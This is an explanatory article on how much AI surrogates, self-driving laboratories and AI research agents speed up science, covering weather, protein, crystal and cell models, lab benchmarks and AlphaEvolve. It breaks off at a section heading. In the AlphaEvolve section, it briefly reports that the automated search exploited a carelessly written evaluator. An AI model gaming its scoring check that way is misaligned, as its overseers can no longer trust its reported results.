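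Some of a surrogate's error comes from the simulation it imitates. If DFT gets a barrier wrong by 3 kcal/mol, a surrogate that reproduces DFT perfectly does too. *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough* (2025) notes that researchers often test surrogates against DFT, DFT against CCSD(T), and CCSD(T) against experiment. A tiny reported error may therefore mean only that the surrogate matches DFT.

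Imperfect copying adds a further error, which shrinks as the training set grows. Lee and Dieng confirmed this on molecules similar to those in training. They then took networks trained only on stable molecules, in which the closest atoms were 0.96 to 1.33 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and used them to predict the energy of hydrogen, the simplest molecule, at different distances between its two atoms. The true energy is lowest at 0.77 ångströms, but the networks predicted an almost constant energy with a slight peak there. Neither more data nor larger networks fixed this.

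Five leading models with much larger training sets handled hydrogen well but gave physically impossible results for other pairs of atoms, such as oxygen and fluorine. All five also predicted that two bare protons would bind strongly, although like charges repel at every distance. Few chemists need that calculation, but the mistake suggests that the models had learned to interpolate between their training examples without learning the law of electric repulsion.

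This weakness matters because bonds stretch and break in every chemical reaction. Huerta and colleagues write that standard potentials fail catastrophically when bonds break, because the training data consist mostly of molecules near their resting shapes. A version of AIMNet2 trained on reaction data came within 0.5 kcal/mol on a well-studied family of reactions. In that case, the fix required new data on breaking bonds, which researchers first had to calculate with the slower method.

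### Weather: a new check every day

Weather forecasting offers some of the best evidence that learned models can match a physical simulation. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of motion and heat on a supercomputer, while an AI model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language review, summarizes the results so far. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat a leading physics model on more than 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. The American weather agency NOAA began running its own AI model in December 2025, using 0.3% of the computing power of its physics model.

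DeepMind's researchers ran the GraphCast comparison themselves, but forecasters have since seen similar gains in daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put an AI model into operation in February 2025 and added a version that gives a range of possible forecasts in July 2025. Both beat its physics models on most measures. In May 2026 ECMWF introduced an updated version of the first model, which also did better on waves and snow cover. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* publishes a ranking of AI and physics models, with scores updated daily.

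How accurate an AI weather forecast looks depends on what it is compared with. ECMWF found that its AI forecasts looked worse than the physics forecasts over the first few days when it compared both with the physics system's own estimate of the weather. The difference disappeared when it compared them with measurements from weather stations and balloons. High in the atmosphere, though, the AI model was worse in both comparisons.

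Physics models are also still better at forecasting some of the most dangerous weather. Lee reports a May 2026 paper in *Science Advances* in which a physics model consistently beat three AI models, including GraphCast, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A record falls outside the range of past weather, so an AI model has no example of it to learn from, while the equations of physics still apply.

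Most AI forecasts also start from a map of current conditions, which conventional software makes by combining observations with a short physics-based forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that predicts directly from observations, without this map. Even if that works well, AI weather models will mainly have replaced a supercomputer, saving computing power and minutes of waiting. They will not have replaced physical experiments, since weather forecasting didn't rely on them.

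### Proteins: learning from measured shapes

Protein structure prediction replaces some laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape can take months or years. Physicists know the forces involved, but a simulation has to advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second would take 500 billion steps.

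DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids, without simulating how it folds. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, together with the sequences of related proteins. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error of about 1 ångström in the backbone's position, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

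Biologists still need to check the AlphaFold predictions that matter most. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even confident ones sometimes put parts of the protein in the wrong position. They concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up measurement but don't replace it.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with drugs and other molecules. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested it and similar models by altering the pocket where a small molecule normally sits, so that the molecule should no longer bind. The models often placed the molecule there anyway. As with the two protons, they seem to have learned what usually happens better than the forces that cause it. That is good enough for most natural proteins, which resemble others in the database, but a drug designer often wants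 to know about a combination nobody has measured.

### Crystals: stable, new and useful

GNoME, another DeepMind project, used a surrogate to search for new crystals. Software proposed structures by modifying known ones, a neural network estimated their energies, and DFT calculations checked the most promising. Training on the results improved the network with each round. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with those already known. About 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with each other. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

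"Stable" here means only that, according to DFT at absolute zero, the crystal would not lower its energy by breaking up into other known compounds. The calculation doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful.

The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined a sample of the list in 2024 and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Some were close variants of familiar compounds, and others contained rare radioactive elements that would rule out most uses. DeepMind defended its claims and said laboratories had made hundreds of the predicted materials.

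Both sides can be right. The 736 crystals are good evidence that the energy calculations often identify structures that can exist, but we can't infer much from them about how many of the other 380,000 could be made. They also don't address the objection about usefulness, because GNoME searched only for stability. GNoME removed a bottleneck in proposing crystals, but most of the work of making and testing them remains. Some laboratories now use robots for this work.

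### Cells: no equations and too few experiments

Biologists want to predict what happens in a cell when they switch a gene on or off. They have no usable equations for a whole cell, so several groups have trained large neural networks on measurements from millions of cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

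One test of deep-learning models used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together, then measured the activity of about 19,000 genes. The models were trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. The competing method used no neural network and simply added the effect of changing gene A to the effect of changing gene B. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this sum.

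Adding the two effects can't predict which pairs have a joint effect that differs from the sum. Biologists care most about these pairs, so a deep model that could find them might still have been useful. None found them better than a baseline that always predicted no change from an untreated cell. When the team tested genes that were never changed in the training data, none of the deep models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results.

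The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but other papers have reported similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia, at the drug company Pfizer, reached a similar conclusion in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* added evidence from four more datasets on a related task.

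Other researchers are more hopeful. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* presents a model designed to learn from many kinds of perturbation experiments, including chemical ones. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that the large models do better on some newer measures, but concludes that the question is still open.

The most accurate method in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' test of unseen genes was a linear model trained on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Training on vast collections of data from undisturbed cells helped only a little. Such data contain little information about what a disturbance would do, and only more experiments can supply that information, so better simulation in this field depends on faster laboratory work.

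### Weak competitors in fluid dynamics

Simple methods can rival learned models even where scientists know the equations. Engineers calculate the flow of air and water with partial differential equations, and many papers report neural networks that solve these equations hundreds or thousands of times faster than standard software. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked whether those comparisons were fair.

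They set two rules. A paper must compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because standard software also gets much faster when the user accepts a rougher answer. It must also compare the network with an efficient standard method, since some standard methods are orders of magnitude slower than others. They found 82 papers that compared speeds, of which 76 reported that machine learning was faster, 4 reported that it was slower and 2 had similar or mixed results. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 possibly did, and 14 made a fair comparison. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller speedups.

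McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons against stronger standard methods, and the standard method won seven. One network that had looked 24 times faster than its competitor turned out to be 10 times slower than the stronger method. Another network's advantage fell from a factor of about 1,000 to 7.

Failures also seem to go unreported. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative ones, and none gave only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that this is evidence of biased reporting, not proof. Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather, climate and quantum mechanics, so the 79% doesn't apply to the fields above. But it is a good reason to ask which method a surrogate beat on speed, and at what accuracy, before using its speed-up in a forecast. McGreivy and Hakim recommend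 contests like CASP, where the problem is hard for existing methods and outsiders can verify the answer.

### Agents that set up simulations

Even a fast simulation can take a long time to prepare. To simulate a metal, a researcher has to build a model of the crystal in one program, find a suitable interatomic potential, write instructions for a second program, send the job to a supercomputer and analyse the output in a third program. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that does all of these steps.

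*Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user states the task in ordinary language and a coordinating agent divides it among specialist agents. One creates the crystal, another finds and downloads a potential, and others write the input files, run the job and plot the results. If the simulation fails, a reviewing agent reads the error log and helps correct the instructions. To find a melting point, an agent that can interpret images checks pictures of the atoms and decides whether the sample is half melted, as the method requires, or needs more heat.

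Vriza and colleagues compared the agents with a human expert on six materials, including gold, silicon and two alloys. For five of them, the agents' figures for the spacing of the atoms and the energy holding the crystal together were identical to the expert's. For the sixth, a gold-copper alloy, the spacing differed by 0.2%. But the expert used the same starting structures and potentials that the agents had picked, so the test shows that the agents can carry out the procedure correctly without showing that their results match real metals. The researchers say that the choice of potential affects the results more than anything else, and that a human scientist should oversee that choice.

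Amdahl's law implies that such agents help most where preparation takes longer than the calculation. They also let laboratory chemists run simulations that would otherwise require a specialist, though neither benefit makes the simulations more accurate.

### Four questions to ask of a simulation

The successes and failures above suggest four questions for anyone who wants to know whether a simulation can replace an experiment:

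1. Do scientists know the laws that govern the system?
2. Can they afford to apply those laws in enough detail?
3. Do they have plenty of real measurements to check the results against?
4. Does the new question fall within the range they have already checked?

| Field | Known laws | Affordable detail | Data to check against | Within the checked range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Yes, for several days ahead | New measurements every day | Usually, but not for records |
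| Protein shape | Yes | No | Many measured structures and blind contests | Usually for natural proteins, less often for new drugs |
| Crystals | Yes | With DFT, for many simple crystals | Good for stability, poor for ease of making | Often for stability |
| Cells | No usable equations | No | Few experiments, many on cancer cells | Seldom |

A field doesn't need a clear yes to all four questions. AlphaFold works without a practical simulation of folding because it learned from many measured structures. Good data can make up for missing equations or a lack of computing power, but only within the range that the data cover. The fourth question is therefore the most important for research, much of which takes place outside that range. A clinical trial of a new kind of drug does badly on all four questions, and so does the simulated company that might be used to train an AI chief executive.

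### Screening with a simulation that is often wrong

A simulation that can't replace an experiment can still help choose which experiments to run. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate materials, of which 100 would work, and each test takes a day. If the laboratory tested them at random, it would find about one working material every 100 days.

Now suppose a simulation passes 70% of the materials that work and 10% of those that don't. It passes 70 of the 100 good candidates and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones, or 1,060 in total. About 93% of these will fail in the laboratory, but about one in 15 will work, so the laboratory now finds a working material about every 15 days, an acceleration factor of 6.6. If a surrogate takes one second per candidate, the whole screen takes less than three hours.

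The gain comes from the difference between the two pass rates:

E = r / (br + (1 − b)f)

Here E is the acceleration factor, b is the share of all candidates that work, r is the share of good candidates that pass, and f is the share of bad candidates that pass. When good candidates are rare, E is close to r/f, which is 7 in this example. If the simulation also passed 70% of the bad candidates, it would be no better than chance.

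Laboratories can also use filters in sequence. A fast surrogate might reduce 10,000 candidates to 1,060, which a slower calculation could then check. If the second filter kept 90% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad, it would leave 63 good candidates among 261, or about one in four. This assumes that the two filters make different mistakes. A surrogate trained on DFT shares many of DFT's errors, so following it with a DFT calculation would probably help less than in this example.

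The main drawback of screening is that it rejects some good candidates. Losing 30 good candidates out of 100 hardly matters to a laboratory that needs only one. But if only one candidate in the 10,000 works, there is a 30% chance that the simulation rejects it, and the laboratory could then test every candidate that passed without success. The risk of a wrong rejection is greatest for unusual materials, which are the most likely to lie outside the surrogate's training range and may also be the most valuable.

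The time saved in these examples also depends on the laboratory testing one material at a time. If it could test 100 at once, it would probably find a working one in its first batch even without a simulation.

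## How much faster do automated laboratories learn?

A laboratory that uses a simulation as a filter chooses what to test before it runs any experiments, while a self-driving laboratory chooses again after every result. Software picks an experiment, machines run it and measure the outcome, and the software uses the measurement to pick the next one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts a laboratory as self-driving only if it closes this loop. A robot that works through a list somebody wrote in advance is ordinary automation.

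Robots save time by running more experiments, since they can work all night, and software saves time by choosing experiments well, so that a search needs fewer of them. Most published measurements concern the software's choices.

### Adam and Eve

The idea goes back to two "robot scientists" that Ross King and colleagues built. One of them, Adam, studied the genes of baker's yeast. Its software stored rival hypotheses as logical statements and gave each a probability. It then chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probabilities. This cycle is close to the method Platt recommended to human scientists. King describes Adam as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries this way.

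Eve, the later machine, searched for drugs. It relied less on explicit hypotheses and more on a learned model to choose which compounds to test next. Like Eve, most self-driving laboratories today look for the recipe that works best without trying to explain why it works.

### Choosing the next experiment

The usual method for choosing the next experiment is Bayesian optimisation. Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction and can vary the temperature and the concentration. The software starts with a few results, often from recipes picked at random, and fits a statistical model to them. For every untested recipe, the model predicts a yield, μ, with an uncertainty, σ. The uncertainty is small near recipes the laboratory has already tried and large far from them.

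A rule then turns these two numbers into a score, and the laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score. One common rule is

score = μ + κσ

where κ sets how much the software favours the unknown. Another is expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting zero whenever it falls short.

Suppose the best yield so far is 68%. Recipe A lies close to earlier successes, and the model predicts a yield of 70%, give or take 2. Recipe B lies in an unexplored region, and the model predicts 62%, give or take 15. With κ set to 1, A scores 72 and B scores 77. The expected improvement is about 2.2 percentage points for A and 3.5 for B. Both rules select B despite its lower predicted yield, because its actual yield has a fair chance of being much higher.

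The laboratory tests B and gets a yield of 55%. The software refits the model, which now predicts lower yields around B with less uncertainty, so the software will probably choose A next. The cycle repeats until the laboratory reaches its target or runs out of money.

All this works only if similar recipes tend to give similar results. If every recipe gives the same poor result except one good recipe and its closest variants, the model learns nothing useful until the laboratory happens to try one of those.

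### Six times fewer experiments

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), is the fullest survey of how well this works. They searched Scopus, a database of scientific papers, for work that mentioned both "Bayesian optimization" and "benchmark", and found 4,245 publications, most of them about other uses of the method. A search for "self-driving lab" found 111 studies. They examined each one and found that only 40% had directly tried to measure performance. After excluding tests on invented mathematical functions, they reviewed 42 studies, which reported 63 benchmarks.

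Among the studies that gave an acceleration factor, it ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. A factor of 6 means that the reference method needed six times as many experiments as the software to reach the same result.

The factor tended to grow with the number of variables. To see why, suppose a good recipe has to fall within the best tenth of the range of each variable. A random recipe then has a one in ten chance of being good if there is one variable, but only one in 10,000 if there are four. Software that detects that the yield rises with temperature can stop trying cold recipes, whatever the values of the other three variables, so extra variables slow it down much less than they slow random search.

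Adesiji and colleagues list 33 factors, and only seven come from laboratories that ran new physical experiments for both the method under test and the reference method. Most of the others are retrospective, meaning that the software "ran" an experiment by looking up the result in data a laboratory had already collected. The rest come from computer models of the material or process. The following breakdown groups the 33 factors by source.

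| Source of the results | Number of factors | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| New physical experiments | 7 | 2.5 to 56 | 18 |
| Data from earlier experiments | 19 | 1.3 to 100 | 5 |
| Computer models | 7 | 1.3 to 25 | 7.4 |

The physical experiments have the highest median speedup, but there are only seven results, and some are generous. Two of them come from the same project, a search for tough 3D-printed structures. The researchers compared their software with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The software matched the best design on the grid 18 times faster. Changing the target to the best design that the software itself found within a time limit roughly triples the factor, to 56.

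Another of the seven is a search for bright nanocrystals, with a factor of 37.5. The researchers first made 150 samples spread evenly over the possible recipes. Their software learned from those samples and then beat the best of them in four more experiments. The factor is 150 divided by 4, which leaves out the 150 experiments the software learned from. A laboratory starting from nothing would have needed 154 experiments.

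The factor of 100 comes from simulated experiments on thin metal films, in which 100 guided experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones. The simulation used a statistical model fitted to real measurements.

The published results may also be biased. Research groups have little reason to report a benchmark that their own software lost, and 60% of the studies reported no benchmark. The median of 6 summarizes the published results reasonably well, but the average laboratory might do worse.

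### Beating chance and beating chemists

In 19 of the 33 cases, the reference method was random search, meaning that the laboratory picked recipes by lottery. Researchers like this reference because it is simple and its performance follows from a formula. If a fraction q of all recipes is good enough, the chance that n random trials all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. The search has an even chance of success when

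(1 − q)ⁿ = 1/2

For a recipe in the top 1%, q is 0.01 and n is about 69. With an acceleration factor of 6, the software would need about 12 trials. For a recipe in the top 0.1%, random search needs about 693 trials, and the software would need about 116 at the same acceleration factor.

Chemists don't choose experiments at random, though, so estimating how much research will speed up requires a comparison with people. Very few such comparisons exist. Adesiji and colleagues describe one by Nakayama and colleagues, who asked experts to find the best temperature for making a material, using a computer model of the process. The experts needed 13 or 14 trials and well-tuned Bayesian optimisation needed 10, a speedup of about 1.3 times. The task was easy for people because it had only one variable, so they could picture the problem as a curve.

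In a harder test by Shields and colleagues, 50 expert chemists and the software each tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables, choosing from recipes that a laboratory had already tested. Over the first five experiments the chemists' yields were 15% higher on average, presumably because the software had no knowledge of chemistry built in. The software had overtaken them by the 15th experiment, and within 50 it had found the best recipe, which none of the chemists found.

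In a third study, on battery electrolytes, the factor against a person may have been larger than the factor against random search. The review lists the study as random search against a human, with a factor of 1.3. If that entry follows the same order as the others, random search beat the person. Bayesian optimisation had a factor of 6 over random search in the same study, which would make it about 8 times better than the person. Three studies are too few to settle how large the advantage over a skilled researcher is. It could be anything from slight to large, and it probably depends on how many variables the problem has and how much the researcher already knows about it.

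### When the advantage peaks

The enhancement factor, the counterpart to the acceleration factor, measures how much better the result is after a fixed number of experiments. It is the best result from n guided experiments divided by the best from n reference experiments.

Adesiji and colleagues plotted this figure over the course of each search and found that it rose to a peak at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 experiments for a problem with four variables, and then declined. At the start, the model has too little data to choose experiments well. Towards the end, random search catches up, because the order in which a laboratory tests recipes stops mattering once it has tested most of them.

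The peak enhancement factor ranged from 1.1 to 23. Much of this variation comes from the materials being searched, not the software. If the best material in a family is only 1.2 times as good as the typical one, no method of choosing can achieve a factor above 1.2. In the review's simulations of simple landscapes with a single hill, the contrast between the best and the typical result likewise limited the gain, and the steepness of the hill determined how many experiments it took to reach that gain.

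Random measurement error had little effect on the size of the gain, but in the most complex landscapes it greatly increased the number of experiments needed to reach that gain. A laboratory with a difficult problem might therefore learn faster with a precise robot than with a fast one.

### From experiments to days

Neither factor measures time. North Carolina State University's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* describes a proposal by Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani for seven measures that every self-driving laboratory should report. These include how efficiently the laboratory chooses experiments, but also how long one experiment takes, how long the system runs before somebody has to intervene, how reproducible its results are and how much material it uses.

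A made-up example shows how much these can matter. Suppose the software finds a good recipe in 12 experiments and the robot runs four a day, so each problem takes 3 days. Building and programming the robot took 60 days. A person working by hand can run two experiments a day.

| Alternative to the robot | Experiments | Days by hand | Speed-up per problem | Problems needed to repay the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
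| Random choice | 69 | 34.5 | 11.5 | 2 |
| Skilled chemist | 16 | 8 | 2.7 | 12 |

The second row shows the case where the software outperforms the chemist by a factor of 1.3. The robot is still almost three times faster on each problem, mainly because it runs more experiments a day, but the laboratory must solve a dozen similar problems before it saves any time. If each new problem needs new equipment, it may never save time. A week-long breakdown would also extend a three-day search to ten days.

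Running all 12 experiments at once would save more days, but software that has to choose them all before seeing any results loses most of its advantage over a well-spread set of recipes. Laboratories usually compromise by running experiments in small batches.

The factors also exclude the work of defining the problem. In all these benchmarks, people decided what to optimise, which variables might affect it and how to measure success. If they chose a poor family of materials, finding the best one six times sooner would not help much. Laboratories will also tend to automate problems where samples are easy to make and quick to measure, so the published factors may not apply to other kinds of research.

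### A catalyst in five weeks

One of the largest claimed savings in calendar time concerns a catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. According to Huerta and colleagues, the search took 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks of conventional work, which would make it 12 times faster. But no one carried out the conventional search for comparison, and Edward Sargent, whose group ran the 5-week search, co-wrote the article that repeats the estimate.

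Several things changed at once. Robots made the metal powders, the equipment tested 30 catalysts side by side in two hours, and a machine-learning model used the results to predict which compositions were promising.

People also played a larger part than the phrase "self-driving" suggests. The researchers' model used curves to show how each feature of a catalyst affects the prediction. They redrew some of the curves to fit what they knew about how carbon compounds behave on a metal surface. Huerta and colleagues regard this combination of human expertise and automation as the main innovation. It also means that the factor of 12 can't be credited to the software, or even to automation as a whole.

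### Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests inorganic materials, including battery materials. Robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the lab gets through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. This is best read as an estimate of how fast the lab works. It can't be compared with an acceleration factor of 100, because it doesn't measure how well the lab chooses experiments.

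Even the speed depends on everything going well. Work stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots can't always recover by themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. In the early days the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that a robot could press its start button.

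The larger difficulty was working out what the A-Lab had made. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had produced dozens of new materials in days without human help. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* published a correction in 2026. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) uses the A-Lab as one example in a discussion of what such results can support. A self-driving laboratory's records can show that it made or improved certain targets by stated criteria, but they don't automatically show that a material is new or ready for use.

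This affects speed as well as reputation. If a robot makes 40 samples in two weeks and an expert needs a day to check each one, the checking takes 40 working days, and a faster robot would only lengthen the queue. A laboratory that skips the checks leaves them to other scientists after publication, as happened here.

### Language models as planners

Bayesian optimisation did worse than the fifty chemists at first, probably because it uses no knowledge of chemistry. Several laboratories now let language models, which have a good deal of that knowledge, choose the experiments. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same robot, and is one of the few cases where researchers measured both.

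The task was to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water so that the mixture absorbed light as a target did. After each mixture, the robot measured the absorption at three wavelengths. The agent was Claude Opus 5, which could write and run its own analysis code. The researchers hid from Claude that the task involved colours, so it could not rely on what it knew about dyes. Each method had 48 attempts at each of three targets.

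| Target | Attempts with Bayesian optimisation | Attempts with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The agent needed 52% fewer attempts for the first target and 32% fewer for the second, which are reductions by factors of about 2.1 and 1.5. It fitted several kinds of curve to the data and changed its approach as results came in, but it never used the Bayesian optimisation software available to it.

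The result is promising, but each method tried each target only once, and Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures, so luck may have played a part. The agent began with five mixtures, one with equal parts of every liquid and then each liquid alone. It finished 11 attempts sooner on each of the first two targets, but its shorter opening may account for up to seven of those. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the robot, though this gives them no obvious reason to favour either method.

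The agent took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and Bayesian optimisation took 16, while the robot needed about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast planner would shorten each cycle by less than 7%. A better planner saves time by needing fewer cycles, which cut the search for the first target from about 100 minutes to less than 50.

Language models can also look for explanations. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes SynAgent, which grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. SynAgent kept a written explanation of how the process might work, and tested conditions it predicted would fail as well as ones it predicted would succeed. In 18 experiments it found that good crystals form only above an abrupt threshold, and best between 650 and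 690 °C. This single campaign had no baseline, so it gives no acceleration factor. But a scientist could use the finding in a different furnace or as the starting point for another material, which is harder to do with a single best recipe.

### Getting it right the first time

Google's Gemini models have planned experiments for a furnace that grows films one layer thick from hot gases. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) reports that the models adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, and three different semiconductors then grew on the first attempt. The models also designed a safer way to make an MXene, a type of layered material. The product had a structure similar to that of the intended material, but the researchers still need to confirm how its atoms are arranged.

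The collaborating team at Duke University had expected the semiconductors to take much longer. Haozhe Wang, who leads the team, recalls in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, a Chinese-language interview (Sun, 2026), that students kept saying they needed to read more papers and experiment for several more months. Published recipes often work only on the furnace their authors used, so each laboratory has to adapt them by trial and error. If the students were right, the AI system replaced months of experimental cycles with a single one, without making the furnace any faster. But the months are only the students' estimate, since nobody carried out the longer search. Wang also says that people remained very important and that the work was a collaboration between people and AI, not a fully closed loop.

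Sometimes there is no human time to compare with the automated laboratory's. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* announces that the company's robot laboratory, working with Google's Gemini 4, conceived and confirmed a new chemical process for turning common starting materials into molecular frameworks for drugs in 31 days. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, a trade report, says the companies describe the work as near-autonomous. The 31 days is a measured time, but there is no matching figure for chemists without the system, and inventing a process has no standard duration to use instead.

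The same company's earlier work with OpenAI shows how chemistry limits the pace. One of the reactions takes 18 hours at 60 °C, so a laboratory that waited for each result before choosing the next experiment could fit in only about 40 rounds a month, however fast its software was. Molecule.one runs reactions on a very small scale so that it can do many at once. Automating the work was also hard because laboratory work is designed around people, says Piotr Byrski, who runs the company, and details nobody had noticed became obstacles when a machine had to do it (Сизов, 2026, *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, in Ukrainian). According to the report, the project would have failed without human help.

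### Slower loops in biology

Most of these successes come from chemistry and materials science, where a laboratory can often make and measure a sample within a day. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the full loop in biomedicine, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still "often anecdotal". Each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question, so software has to learn from a few noisy, delayed results.

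A Google prototype shows why automated biology experiments need extra checks. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes AI agents that design molecules and test them with a liquid-handling robot. The software tracks the state of the bench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each well, and checks every plan for collisions and other errors before the robot moves. In a search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, the system identified one as an improvement, but control experiments showed that it did not recognise the protein. The system then changed its design rules and got better results in the next round.

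Without the controls, the system would have spent the following rounds improving a molecule that didn't work. Controls use samples and machine time, so a laboratory tests fewer new designs each day, but they probably shorten the whole search. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot. The account describes a working loop but doesn't estimate the time saved.

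Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that has worked with OpenAI on protein synthesis, has replaced laboratory benches with robots in one of its facilities. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) quotes Reshma Shetty, one of the company's founders, who says that AI has fundamentally changed how she does science and recalls her surprise at first seeing a laboratory notebook entry written by a model. Her account is a personal impression and does not include a measurement or estimate of how much faster the company makes discoveries.

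Eve is also back in use. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to the machine and given it information about the genome and metabolism of yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that Eve can now identify questions, recommend experiments and refine its understanding from the results. Eve therefore does more of what Adam was built for, with far more knowledge to draw on. King predicts that autonomous laboratories will investigate biological systems "much faster than is possible today". For now, he and a colleague, Ievgeniia Tiukova, expect such machines to take over routine cycles of hypothesis and test while people continue to decide what is worth studying.

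## What do AI systems discover when they do the research themselves?

However good Eve's software becomes, its experiments will take as long as yeast takes to grow. But a proof, a faster algorithm or a calculation in theoretical physics can be developed and checked on one computer, and AI systems now produce hundreds of new results in these fields. In biology, they produce many hypotheses that people then have to test.

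### Generate and check

Much computer-only research follows a simple plan: produce a great many candidate answers, score each one automatically, and build on the best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, does this with computer programs. It works in five steps:

1. A person supplies a program that solves the problem, usually badly, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score.
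2. The software picks an earlier program from a database of past attempts and puts it into a prompt, along with other good attempts and their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the program.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The database stores the promising programs, including some that differ a lot from the current leader so that the search doesn't get stuck, and the cycle starts again.

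One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. An evaluator only has to check that no two spheres overlap and count them. The best arrangement then known had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 uses 49. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google also used it to improve the software that assigns jobs to its data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

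Most of these gains are small, partly because people had already worked hard on the same problems. The method also needs a score that rises as the search gets closer to a solution, and an evaluator without loopholes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that the search would exploit a carelessly written evaluator.

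The economics of generate-and-check search come down to a short formula:

C = (g + v) / q

Here C is the average cost of one success, g is the cost of generating a candidate, v is the cost of checking it, and q is the share of candidates that succeed. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 succeeds and each costs 10 cents to generate. If a computer can check a candidate for another 10 cents, a success costs $200. If each check is a $1,000 laboratory test, a success costs about $1 million, and generating the candidates for free would save only $100. A system that works with a laboratory therefore has to raise q by proposing fewer and better candidates.

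### Progress on 372 problems

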